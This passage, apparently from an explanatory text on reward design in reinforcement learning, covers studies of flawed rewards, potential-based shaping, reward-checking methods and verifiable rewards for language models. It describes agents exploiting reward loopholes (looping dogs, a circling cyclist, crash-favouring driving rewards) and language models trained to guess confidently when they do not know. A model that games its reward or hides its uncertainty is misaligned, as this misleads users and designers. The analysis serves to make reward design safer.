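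P23 was nearly right, but the problem is how the reward for waiting compares with the average reward for the trip, not that the reward for waiting is positive. Knox, one of the study's researchers, points out in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all episodes have the same length. Hungry Thirsty always lasts 200 steps, so if P25 had subtracted 0.3 from all four numbers, the agent would still stand at the water, even though the reward for standing there would be 0.

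Booth and colleagues identify this neglect of accumulation as the main cause of the invalid rewards. Their evidence is what participants said while they worked, which is weaker than the evidence that the rewards were wrong. About 25 participants ranked the conditions and 14 submitted a reward that was valid in the hardest layout, so at least 9 must have done both, which means ranking doesn't always lead to an invalid reward. Showing that ranking causes failures would require comparing designers who were told to rank with designers who were told to think about totals.

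The soccer agent that kept tapping the ball was rewarded for each good step, and this causes the same problem in simpler tasks. In an example from Knox's lecture, an agent should reach a goal square quickly. A reward of −1 per step until it arrives is correct, because the total is then minus the travel time. With +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeatedly backing away and returning.

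### Treating reward as a message

People may assign rewards this way because they think of a reward as a comment on what the learner has just done. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea by asking people to train virtual dogs.

The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and its house is at the top right. The correct route is the path up the left side and along the top, and the dog must avoid the garden, which fills the other four squares. The teacher responds to each step on a scale where an electric shock is −1, a scolding is −0.5, no response is 0, praise is +0.5 and a few treats are +1.

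Suppose the owner praises the dog for every correct step, including leaving the garden, scolds it whenever it steps onto a garden square, and gives it treats when it enters the house. Praise is worth 0.5, a scolding −0.5, and the treats 1. Going straight home takes three correct steps, so it is worth 3 × 0.5 + 1, or 2.5. The dog can also go up, up, right, then down through the garden and left, back to where it started. That loop earns four praises and two scoldings, for a net gain of 1. Going home after one loop is worth 3.5, and after two loops 4.5, so the dog does best by repeating the loop and never going home.

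A *positive reward cycle* is a loop that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain, and repeating it yields more reward than the intended behaviour. Ho and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising learner will not learn the intended behaviour from a fixed pattern of feedback that contains such a cycle. The learner settles on the policy with the highest return, which by definition is not the intended one.

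In an even simpler cycle, the dog can pace between the first two squares and earn 0.5 every second step, because the owner praises a step up the path and doesn't respond to a step back down. Whether this is worth more than going home depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, pacing forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, and going straight home is worth about 2.08. At γ = 0.7, the values are about 0.98 and 1.44, so going home is better. At γ = 0, the dog cares only about the response to its next step, so the owner's comments guide it perfectly.

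A learner that treated the feedback as information would not have this problem, because it would infer from the praise which steps the owner wanted and follow them to the goal. Ho and colleagues could therefore tell which kind of learner people have in mind by checking their feedback for cycles.

In the first set of experiments, 39 people each gave feedback on every possible move, shown as 24 single steps by 24 different dogs. The feedback from 36 of them contained a positive cycle. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the participant also judged that a dog would prefer that mixture of feedback to nothing. The six-step loop described above earned an average of +1.20. Some 15 people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step along the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by pacing back and forth. In an earlier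 report on the same data, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one person whose feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

Perhaps people regard a biscuit as a reward and "good dog" as a comment, and the scale mixed the two. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people, half of whom could choose only physical responses, such as a shock or a rub, and half only verbal ones. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group contained cycles.

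The second set of experiments tested whether the cycles disappear as training goes on. People taught one dog over several days. Unknown to them, the dog followed a script in which it improved regardless of their feedback and then walked the six-step loop near the end. After two perfect days, 37 teachers gave the loop an average of +0.67. After seven perfect days, another 41 teachers gave it +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Teachers still gave some praise for correct steps along the path, though less than before, so other loops may still have earned a net reward. The teachers may have been removing an incentive to loop, or they may have stopped praising a trained dog for routine work. The dog had never exploited the loop before, so they had no particular reason to correct it.

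In the third set, which had three experiments with 180 people each, the teachers trained real learning algorithms, presented as dogs in two experiments and as a four-year-old boy in the other. Some algorithms maximised reward, and others treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path. The second kind also learned to finish the route, while the reward-maximisers often lingered on the path collecting praise. The reward-maximisers were capable of learning the whole task, since a simulated teacher could teach it to every algorithm by giving a large reward for entering the house, punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path, and otherwise giving nothing.

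The human teachers did not correct the cycles, even as they watched learners exploit them. They did not reduce praise for intermediate steps any more for reward-maximisers than for the other learners. In one experiment, they gave more praise to the reward-maximisers that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting that praise.

The habit makes sense between people. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. He keeps writing that way after he graduates and the praise ends. If he had written clearly only to collect praise, he would have stopped. A person who interprets feedback as advice keeps following it after the teacher leaves, but a machine trained to maximise the same feedback may unlearn the behaviour when the feedback stops.

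The dog trainers were online workers who gave feedback one step at a time, whereas an engineer writes a reward function in advance. But the pattern resembles P25's. Booth and colleagues connect it to a 2015 finding by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone that people without expertise teach *myopically*, judging the present action and mostly ignoring how rewards add up. One remedy is to make the learner equally myopic, like the dog with γ = 0. That prevents cycles that take several steps, but the learner can't use what it knows about later consequences, and the teacher has to give feedback on every situation the learner may meet.

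### Bonuses that cancel out

Engineers encountered positive reward cycles long before anyone tested whether dog trainers create them. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to teach a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

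When a rider travels in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings the rider about 60 metres closer to a distant goal, and the other half takes the rider about 60 metres further away. If the rider is rewarded for moving closer but not penalised for moving away, every lap adds to the total reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to bonuses like this one and found the form that avoids them. This is the bonus for moving from s to s′ given earlier, in which Φ(s) is called the *potential* of state s:

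F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the dog example, the potential can be minus half the number of steps left to the house. The four path squares then have potentials of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and the house has 0. Garden squares can have any fixed potential, such as −2. With γ = 1, each step along the path earns +0.5, the same reward the owner's praise gave.

| Step of the loop | Praise and scolding | Potential-based bonus |
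|---|---|---|
| Up | +0.5 | −1.5 − (−2) = +0.5 |
| Up | +0.5 | −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5 |
| Right | +0.5 | −0.5 − (−1) = +0.5 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 |
| Down, still in the garden | −0.5 | −2 − (−2) = 0 |
| Left, back to the start | +0.5 | −2 − (−2) = 0 |
| Total | +1.0 | 0 |

The dog gets the same reward on the way up the path, but it loses all of that reward when it leaves. Changing the garden's potential would only change where on the loop the dog loses it.

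The proof that this works in general takes one line. Add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends after T steps in s_T. The first bonus contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, discounted once, contains −γΦ(s₁). Every potential in between cancels in the same way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of the end state is 0, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did on the way. (With γ below 1, the bonuses around a single loop may not add up to exactly zero, but an agent that loops forever gets the same discounted total.) Adding the same amount to the return of every policy can't change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that a bonus of any other form can make the best policy a bad one unless the designer knows more about the environment.

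A participant in the Hungry Thirsty study could have kept the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] and added potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 for any state in which the agent is not thirsty. Without discounting, the agent would then gain a point when it quenched its thirst and lose a point when it became thirsty again. This would give it a reason to find the water but not to stay there.

Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the bonus won't change which policy is best, so any error in the original reward remains. It doesn't guarantee faster learning, which is the purpose of shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, the results were much less sensitive to how large the designer made the potential-based terms.

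### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Each trial tests a reward together with an algorithm and its settings, so the designer may end up with a reward that suits only that combination. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting* the reward, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely to work well on new data.

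One study measured how much a reward's success depends on the learner by training agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. It used Q-learning, a simple algorithm, with ten agents per reward, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. It then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

The rankings had very little in common. The researchers compared them with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means the two rankings agreed on only about 53.5% of pairs. Changing it from 0.99 to 0.5 gave 0.04, and from 0.8 to 0.5 gave 0.12. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates,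 gave 0.11.

Some rewards did very well with one discount factor (γ) and very badly with another. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept agents fed for about 47 of the 200 steps in an average training episode at γ = 0.8, but for only about 6 at γ = 0.99. The researchers had picked this reward because the difference was so large, so chance could have exaggerated it, but these figures come from 1,000 further trials.

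The study also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards that participants had written and that were valid in easy layouts. The rankings for PPO and A2C had a tau of 0.25, and those for the other five pairs of algorithms had taus between −0.08 and 0.13.

These low correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. With ten agents per reward, each ranking contains some noise, which pulls tau towards zero. The natural baseline would be the tau between two identical repeats of the experiment. The 5,196 rewards also include many that nobody would sensibly write, and how bad rewards rank against each other hardly matters.

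For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1], the plain measure of success. For Q-learning at γ = 0.99, the best of the 5,196 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the same reward multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. In a task of fixed length, those changes don't affect which policy is best. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small penalty for thirst beat every reward based only on food. So a designer can't tell from the task alone whether shaping helps on this kind of grid, because that depends on the learner and how long it trains.

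Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the researchers' test. The researchers retrained agents on all of each person's rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a person as having overfitted if, with any of the three, an abandoned reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes.

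P20 submitted rewards that worked much worse than an earlier attempt. With an algorithm called DDQN, the early rewards, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], kept agents fed for about 28 steps per episode, while the submitted rewards, [−5, 15, 5, 100], kept them fed for about 0.2 steps per episode.

The 68% figure may overstate how common overfitting was. The threshold was four extra fed steps per 200-step episode, and with several abandoned rewards and three algorithms, each person had many chances to cross it. The test also excluded the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. It therefore shows that people often discarded a reward that would have worked better in other set-ups, but not that their final choice was better in their own, as overfitting strictly requires. Some participants may simply have chosen badly after seeing a few noisy training runs.

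Overfitting a reward to one algorithm and its settings can do harm only when the reward is used with others. If a team removes a component from an algorithm and performance drops, the component may have been useful, or the reward may have been tuned to an algorithm that included it. A benchmark that gives everyone the same reward has a similar problem, since the reward may favour whichever algorithm its designers used.

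### Easy cases and folklore

The fall from 83% to 47% suggests that people also trust a reward because it works in the cases they happen to try. Participants were supposed to write one reward that worked in every layout, but each new agent they trained got a random layout. Food and water are in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible placements, so someone who trained three agents, the minimum, had a (2/3)³ chance, about 30%, of never seeing such a layout. By the rough calculation, P25's reward looks acceptable at distance 3, so a good result there would not have revealed the problem.

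The study's one-hour limit encouraged this habit because it left little time for testing. Real projects have more time, but they also have far more than 12 layouts. Even someone who came across a hard layout could easily misread the agent's behavior, because an agent that stands at the water may be following its reward perfectly, yet it looks much like one that hasn't learned the way to the food. Booth and colleagues take the study's result as support for *inverse reward design*, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as a definitive statement of it.

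Participants based some choices on hearsay. P25 said, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important". The researchers classify this as folklore, one of six ways in which participants made decisions, alongside intuition, hypotheses, reasons, trial and error, and picking at random. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy, but it can make a neural network learn better or worse. The rule lacks any guidance on when to scale, in which direction or by how much. P20's final reward was roughly a hundred times larger than the early attempt that did much better with DDQN, although the change of scale may not be the reason.

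Participants switched between these approaches, often within a session. Half gave a reason for changing their reward at least once. P5, for example, noticed that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would punish the agent on its way back to the water. P28 carefully ranked three conditions and then gave the fourth "some arbitrary small value".

This evidence comes from one small grid and a group made up almost entirely of students. Published research on self-driving cars offers a partial check. Knox's lecture summarises a review of 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, of which 13 shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. Of the eight papers with shaping that the reviewers examined in detail, none used a recognised safe method such as potentials, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping. Eight papers described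 how the reward was designed, and all eight used trial and error. Shaping without safeguards is therefore common among professionals too. We can't tell from the review whether they also ranked states one at a time, because a published reward function doesn't show what its designer was thinking.

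## Checking a reward before training on it

A designer can find many faults in a reward with pencil and paper. She imagines two ways the agent might behave, adds up the reward for each, and sees whether the better behaviour gets the higher total. The comparison between staying at the water and walking to the food was one such check, and it took only a few lines. A training run can take days, and if the agent then fails, the designer still has to work out whether the reward or the algorithm was at fault.

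### Eight sanity checks

The review of self-driving research in Knox's lecture comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which also proposes eight checks for any reward function:

1. *Unsafe shaping.* A reward should measure outcomes, so the designer looks for terms that judge the method instead, such as a penalty for changing lanes.
2. *Preference order.* If people agree that one course of events is better than another, it should have the higher return.
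3. *Risk tolerance.* The designer works out what chance of disaster is worth taking under the reward, and compares it with the chance people would accept.
4. *Learnable loopholes.* If trained agents keep doing something undesirable, the designer calculates whether it increases their return.
5. *Missing attributes.* She looks for outcomes that matter but that no term measures, such as passengers' comfort.
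6. *Redundant attributes.* She looks for outcomes that two terms both count, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill cover the same dent.
7. *Trial and error.* She asks whether she changed the reward because she understood the task better, or only because the agent then did better.
8. *Incomplete specification.* She writes down the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step.

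A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning. The fourth check normally requires a trained agent, but a designer who can think of a loophole can calculate its return before training.

Knox and colleagues examined 10 of their 19 papers closely, and 9 of the 10 left out part of the specification in the eighth check. The length of a time step can determine whether a penalty is large enough to matter. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) gave a simulated car up to 5 points per step for its speed and took away 10 for a collision. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the car can earn back the penalty in a fifth of a second. Like P25's numbers, these are reasonable judgments of single moments but give the wrong result when added up.

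### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone with a stake prefers the parked car.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) published a reward along with CARLA, their driving simulator. The car gains 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h it adds to its speed. It loses 2 points for moving entirely into the opposite lane, 2 for moving entirely onto the pavement, and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. Suppose the route is 1 km long, and the car reaches 60 km/h and leaves its lane just before the crash. Its return is

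500 + 0.05 × 60 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501.

The crash scores much higher than leaving the car parked, which gets a reward of 0. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where that may be reasonable.)

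Both of the rewards that passed earlier failed the third check. Isele and colleagues (2018) wrote one of them to train a car to cross a junction. The car loses 0.01 for every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds.

| Outcome | Time penalty | Other reward | Return |
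|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never move | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Cross safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and staying put have the same expected return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five safe crossings for every crash. As each crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 0.11 km. Any car that does better than this gets a higher return by driving than by staying put.

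The other reward set the strictest standard of the nine, at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Their figures depend on assumed routes and speeds and ignore discounting, but the gap is so large that even sizeable errors would not close it. For example, discounting by 0.99 per step changes the figure for the junction only from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km.

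By the same estimate, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. The CARLA reward gives the car about 1,000 points per kilometre, so the penalty for a crash would have to be about 2 million points to require even that level of safety.

A practical objection to such a penalty is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, so it would quickly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and the final reward still sets how much risk is acceptable. They leave it to later work to show that this trains a good driver.

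They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the designer does not have to invent an exchange rate between collisions and minutes. Some of these prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

Pricing does not help if a term measures the wrong thing. Suppose a reward includes the fraction of its route that a taxi completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

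### Measuring agreement with a ranking

A single comparison can show that a reward is wrong, but it does not help much in choosing between two imperfect rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparisons into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of sample behaviours, the designer ranks the same behaviours by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the Kendall's tau of the Hungry Thirsty study with an adjustment for ties:

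(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

The CARLA reward gives returns of 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. A person would rank parking above crashing, so the reward matches the person's ranking on two of the three pairs and contradicts it on one. The coefficient is therefore (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The junction reward puts its three outcomes in the right order and scores a perfect 1, even though a car that crashes every 110 metres still earns more by driving than by not driving.

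To catch this, the ranking has to include gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, arriving is worth 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. The fourth item is a gamble in which the car arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4.

| Rank | By return | By a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrive (10) | Arrive |
| 2 | Gamble (4) | Park |
| 3 | Park (0) | Gamble |
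| 4 | Crash (−50) | Crash |

Five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the designer changes the reward for a crash to −91, the gamble is worth −0.1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But a car that crashes on 5% of its trips is still worth 4.95, well above parking, because a perfect coefficient only shows agreement on the items in the ranking. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so misordering a gamble on a crash and a parked car lowers it by the same amount as swapping two nearly identical trips.

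Calculating the coefficient doesn't require training an agent or knowing the correct reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations.

### Do the scores help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in Hungry Thirsty with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. For each pair of rewards, participants chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours. Each person did this with the rewards alone, with the coefficient as well, and with the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings.

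With the rewards alone, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. With the coefficient they did so 93% of the time, and with the plot as well, 95%. Their average mental workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the rewards alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both. They also seemed to work faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include producing a ranking.

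These are large effects for a small study, but the test was favourable. The "expert" was the task metric, time spent fed, which the researchers also used to decide which reward had trained better agents. A participant could do well just by choosing the higher coefficient. The study therefore shows that the coefficient predicts training results on this grid when the ranking is right, but it gives little evidence about whether people can produce the right ranking.

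A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners chose the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. This time the expert was a person, one of the study's authors, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of the pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, the five people in the control group saw the return of both clips in each pair. The other six also saw the coefficient.

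Agents trained on the control group's final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time, against 63% for the group with the coefficient (p = 0.042). Agents trained on the reward that comes with Lunar Lander landed every time. The control group's average has a standard error of 0.20, which with five people means that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked, the gap between the groups would have roughly halved. The group with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they changed the weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50 for the control group.

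An algorithm can also choose the weights. Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count of matching pairs with a smooth curve, so that a program could adjust the weights gradually to raise the score. Agents trained on the resulting Lunar Lander rewards landed 70% of the time, against 50% for agents trained on rewards learned from comparisons in the usual way, though the difference was not statistically significant. A reward fitted to a ranking will tend to agree with that ranking, so the designer needs to check it against other comparisons that she held back from the fitting.

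### Treating the written reward as evidence

Suppose a designer wants a robot to fetch gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. The reward gives lava a weight of 0 because she never thought about lava. If the robot later comes across lava, it will walk straight through.

Inverse reward design addresses this problem. Hadfield-Menell et al. (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should interpret the written reward in the light of the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that she tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those environments. In symbols, the probability that she writes reward w when her true reward is w* is proportional to

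exp(β × R*(behaviour that is best under w)),

where R* is the return under the true reward and β expresses how reliable she is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

The test environment affects how much a robot can learn from the designer's choice of reward. Suppose lava is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10-point penalty, and the designer, who could give it a weight of 0 or −10, chooses 0. If her test map had no lava, both weights would have led to the same path, so the robot learns nothing about lava from her choice and the odds stay even.

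Now suppose the map had lava on the shortest route. Going through it is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −2 if it isn't, and going round is worth 6 either way. With β = 1, a designer who knows lava is harmless writes 0 with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.88. A designer who knows it is harmful writes 0 with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁶), or about 0.0003. The same 0 is now almost conclusive evidence that lava is harmless.

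A robot that trained without lava should go round on this map, because the direct route averages (8 − 2)/2, or 3, which is less than the 6 for going round. Hadfield-Menell et al. go further and have the robot plan cautiously, giving extra weight to the bad possibilities. Their experiments suggest that this reduces the harm from a badly specified reward. But the robot has to be able to tell lava from dirt, and the method takes a lot of computation because it requires a plan for every reward the designer might have written. In practice, researchers use a sample of those rewards.

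The same reasoning is useful to a designer who doesn't intend to build such a robot. She can check which numbers in her reward would have changed the agent's behaviour in her test environments if they had been different. The other numbers are untested, however carefully she chose them.

### Choosing the environments

If a reward is evidence about one environment, a designer could write a separate reward for each environment and let a program combine them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, compared this with the usual approach of finding one reward that works in all of them. They recruited 30 people online to set reward weights with sliders for a grid world, and 60 to do the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase.

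Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the combined reward also had 69.8% less *regret*, the gap between the robot's return and the best possible return. The inference could have caused part of this reduction, so the researchers also applied it to the single rewards, and separate designs still did better.

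Further grid-world experiments showed when separate design helps. The task had five types of terrain. Separate design did better when each environment contained three or four of them, but the two methods were about equal when each contained two or all five. With two types, the problem is easy with either method, and with five, the designer has to balance all of them at once in every environment. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, though its regret was lower overall.

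Someone still has to choose the environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program do this. After the designer writes each reward, the program looks for an environment that would best narrow down her true reward, and asks her to revise her reward for it. The current reward often fails in these environments. Earlier, in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had a program ask the designer to compare rewards, choosing the most informative comparisons. This did substantially better than ordinary inverse reward design in their tests.

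Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards for a simplified lane-merging task over four rounds. The environments were chosen by this method, at random, or by a formula that counted traffic and obstacles close to the car as difficult. The method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in environments the experts had not seen.

Some of the environments it found looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. The experts rated these near misses as bad driving, but they passed all seven of the researchers' automatic tests for violations, so a search for failed tests would not have found them.

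### Behaviours nobody compares and goals nobody can rank

All these checks depend on somebody supplying the right cases. An agent may try millions of behaviours during training, while a designer compares perhaps a dozen. Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 behaviours in Hungry Thirsty closely matched those from 1,200, which suggests that a dozen can be enough on a small grid. But they took the behaviours from partly trained agents, so both sets would miss any strategy that none of those agents had discovered. The program by He and Dragan is similarly limited to environments that its simulator can generate.

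Missing terms are also hard to find by adjusting weights. The Lunar Lander study assumed that the eight features were enough to describe a good landing. If people care about something that none of the features measures, two behaviours can differ in that respect and still have the same return under every choice of weights.

Most of the experiments left out the hardest part of reward design, which is deciding what counts as good. The participants in both studies of the coefficient received a finished set of preferences, and Ratner and colleagues showed their participants the path the robot should take. Only He and Dragan's experts had to decide for themselves what good driving was. The tasks were also simple, with a few weights to set and behaviour that a person could judge at a glance.

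People cannot always rank two outcomes. A passenger may be unable to say whether a slightly faster trip is worth a slightly rougher one, which is the completeness problem again. If she leaves such pairs out, the coefficient covers only the easy cases, and if she guesses, it measures agreement with her guesses on those pairs. People may also disagree, as when passengers want the car to keep moving and pedestrians want it to stop. No reward can match both rankings, so someone has to choose between them before the coefficient is meaningful.

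## Rewarding answers that can be marked right or wrong

When a question has a known answer, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one and returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards, reports that most open reasoning models depend on it. But a rule with only two scores gives the same 0 to a wild guess that fails, to "I don't know", and to a correct answer that the program doesn't recognise.

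### Why guessing wins

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if the model knew it. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Under a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing is the best policy, because any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A random date is right about one time in 365, so it earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

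When a correct answer scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, GRPO can train a model to guess. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, with five replies of "I don't know", two wrong guesses and one lucky guess. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven answers get about −0.38 each. Training therefore discourages each honest "I don't know" as much as each wrong guess. If none of the guesses had been right, every advantage would have been zero. This reward therefore sometimes trains the model to guess more on such questions, but never to guess less.

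Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on benchmarks, because developers use benchmark scores to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Even if a developer used a better training reward, a model that abstains when unsure would therefore score lower on most leaderboards than one that guesses.

False answers begin before the model is trained with rewards, however. It first learns from a huge body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance instead, but the 1-or-0 rule doesn't reward it for doing so.

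### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a wrong answer costs k points. An answer that is right with probability p is then worth p − k(1 − p) on average. If the model should answer only when p is above some threshold t, an answer at exactly that threshold should be worth 0, the same as abstaining:

t − k(1 − t) = 0, so k = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. The calculation is the same as for the car at the junction, with "I don't know" in place of staying put.

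Someone still has to choose t, and a question about a drug dose needs a different value from a pub quiz question. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting to the stated one. If the threshold is hidden, a model that suits one user will answer too often or too rarely for another.

A large penalty could also make training difficult. With a penalty of 3, a model that answers every question and gets 40% right scores an average of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6, or −1.4 per question, while never answering would score 0. The best policy is to answer only the questions it is likely to get right, but the model must first learn which those are. Refusing everything is easier to learn, and once the model stops answering, it gets no rewards for correct answers. Engineers have the same worry about self-driving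 cars that learn never to move.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold, a designer can ask the model how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Write c for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard way of grading forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p − p(q − 1)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to

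p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted part is zero when q = p, so the model earns the most by stating the true probability. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. An answer given with its true probability never earns less than 0 on average, so the model has no incentive to stop answering.

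Some other scoring rules that reward honest probabilities fail here. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, but Damani and colleagues prove that the scheme works for scoring rules that do limit the penalty, provided the reward for correctness is large enough.

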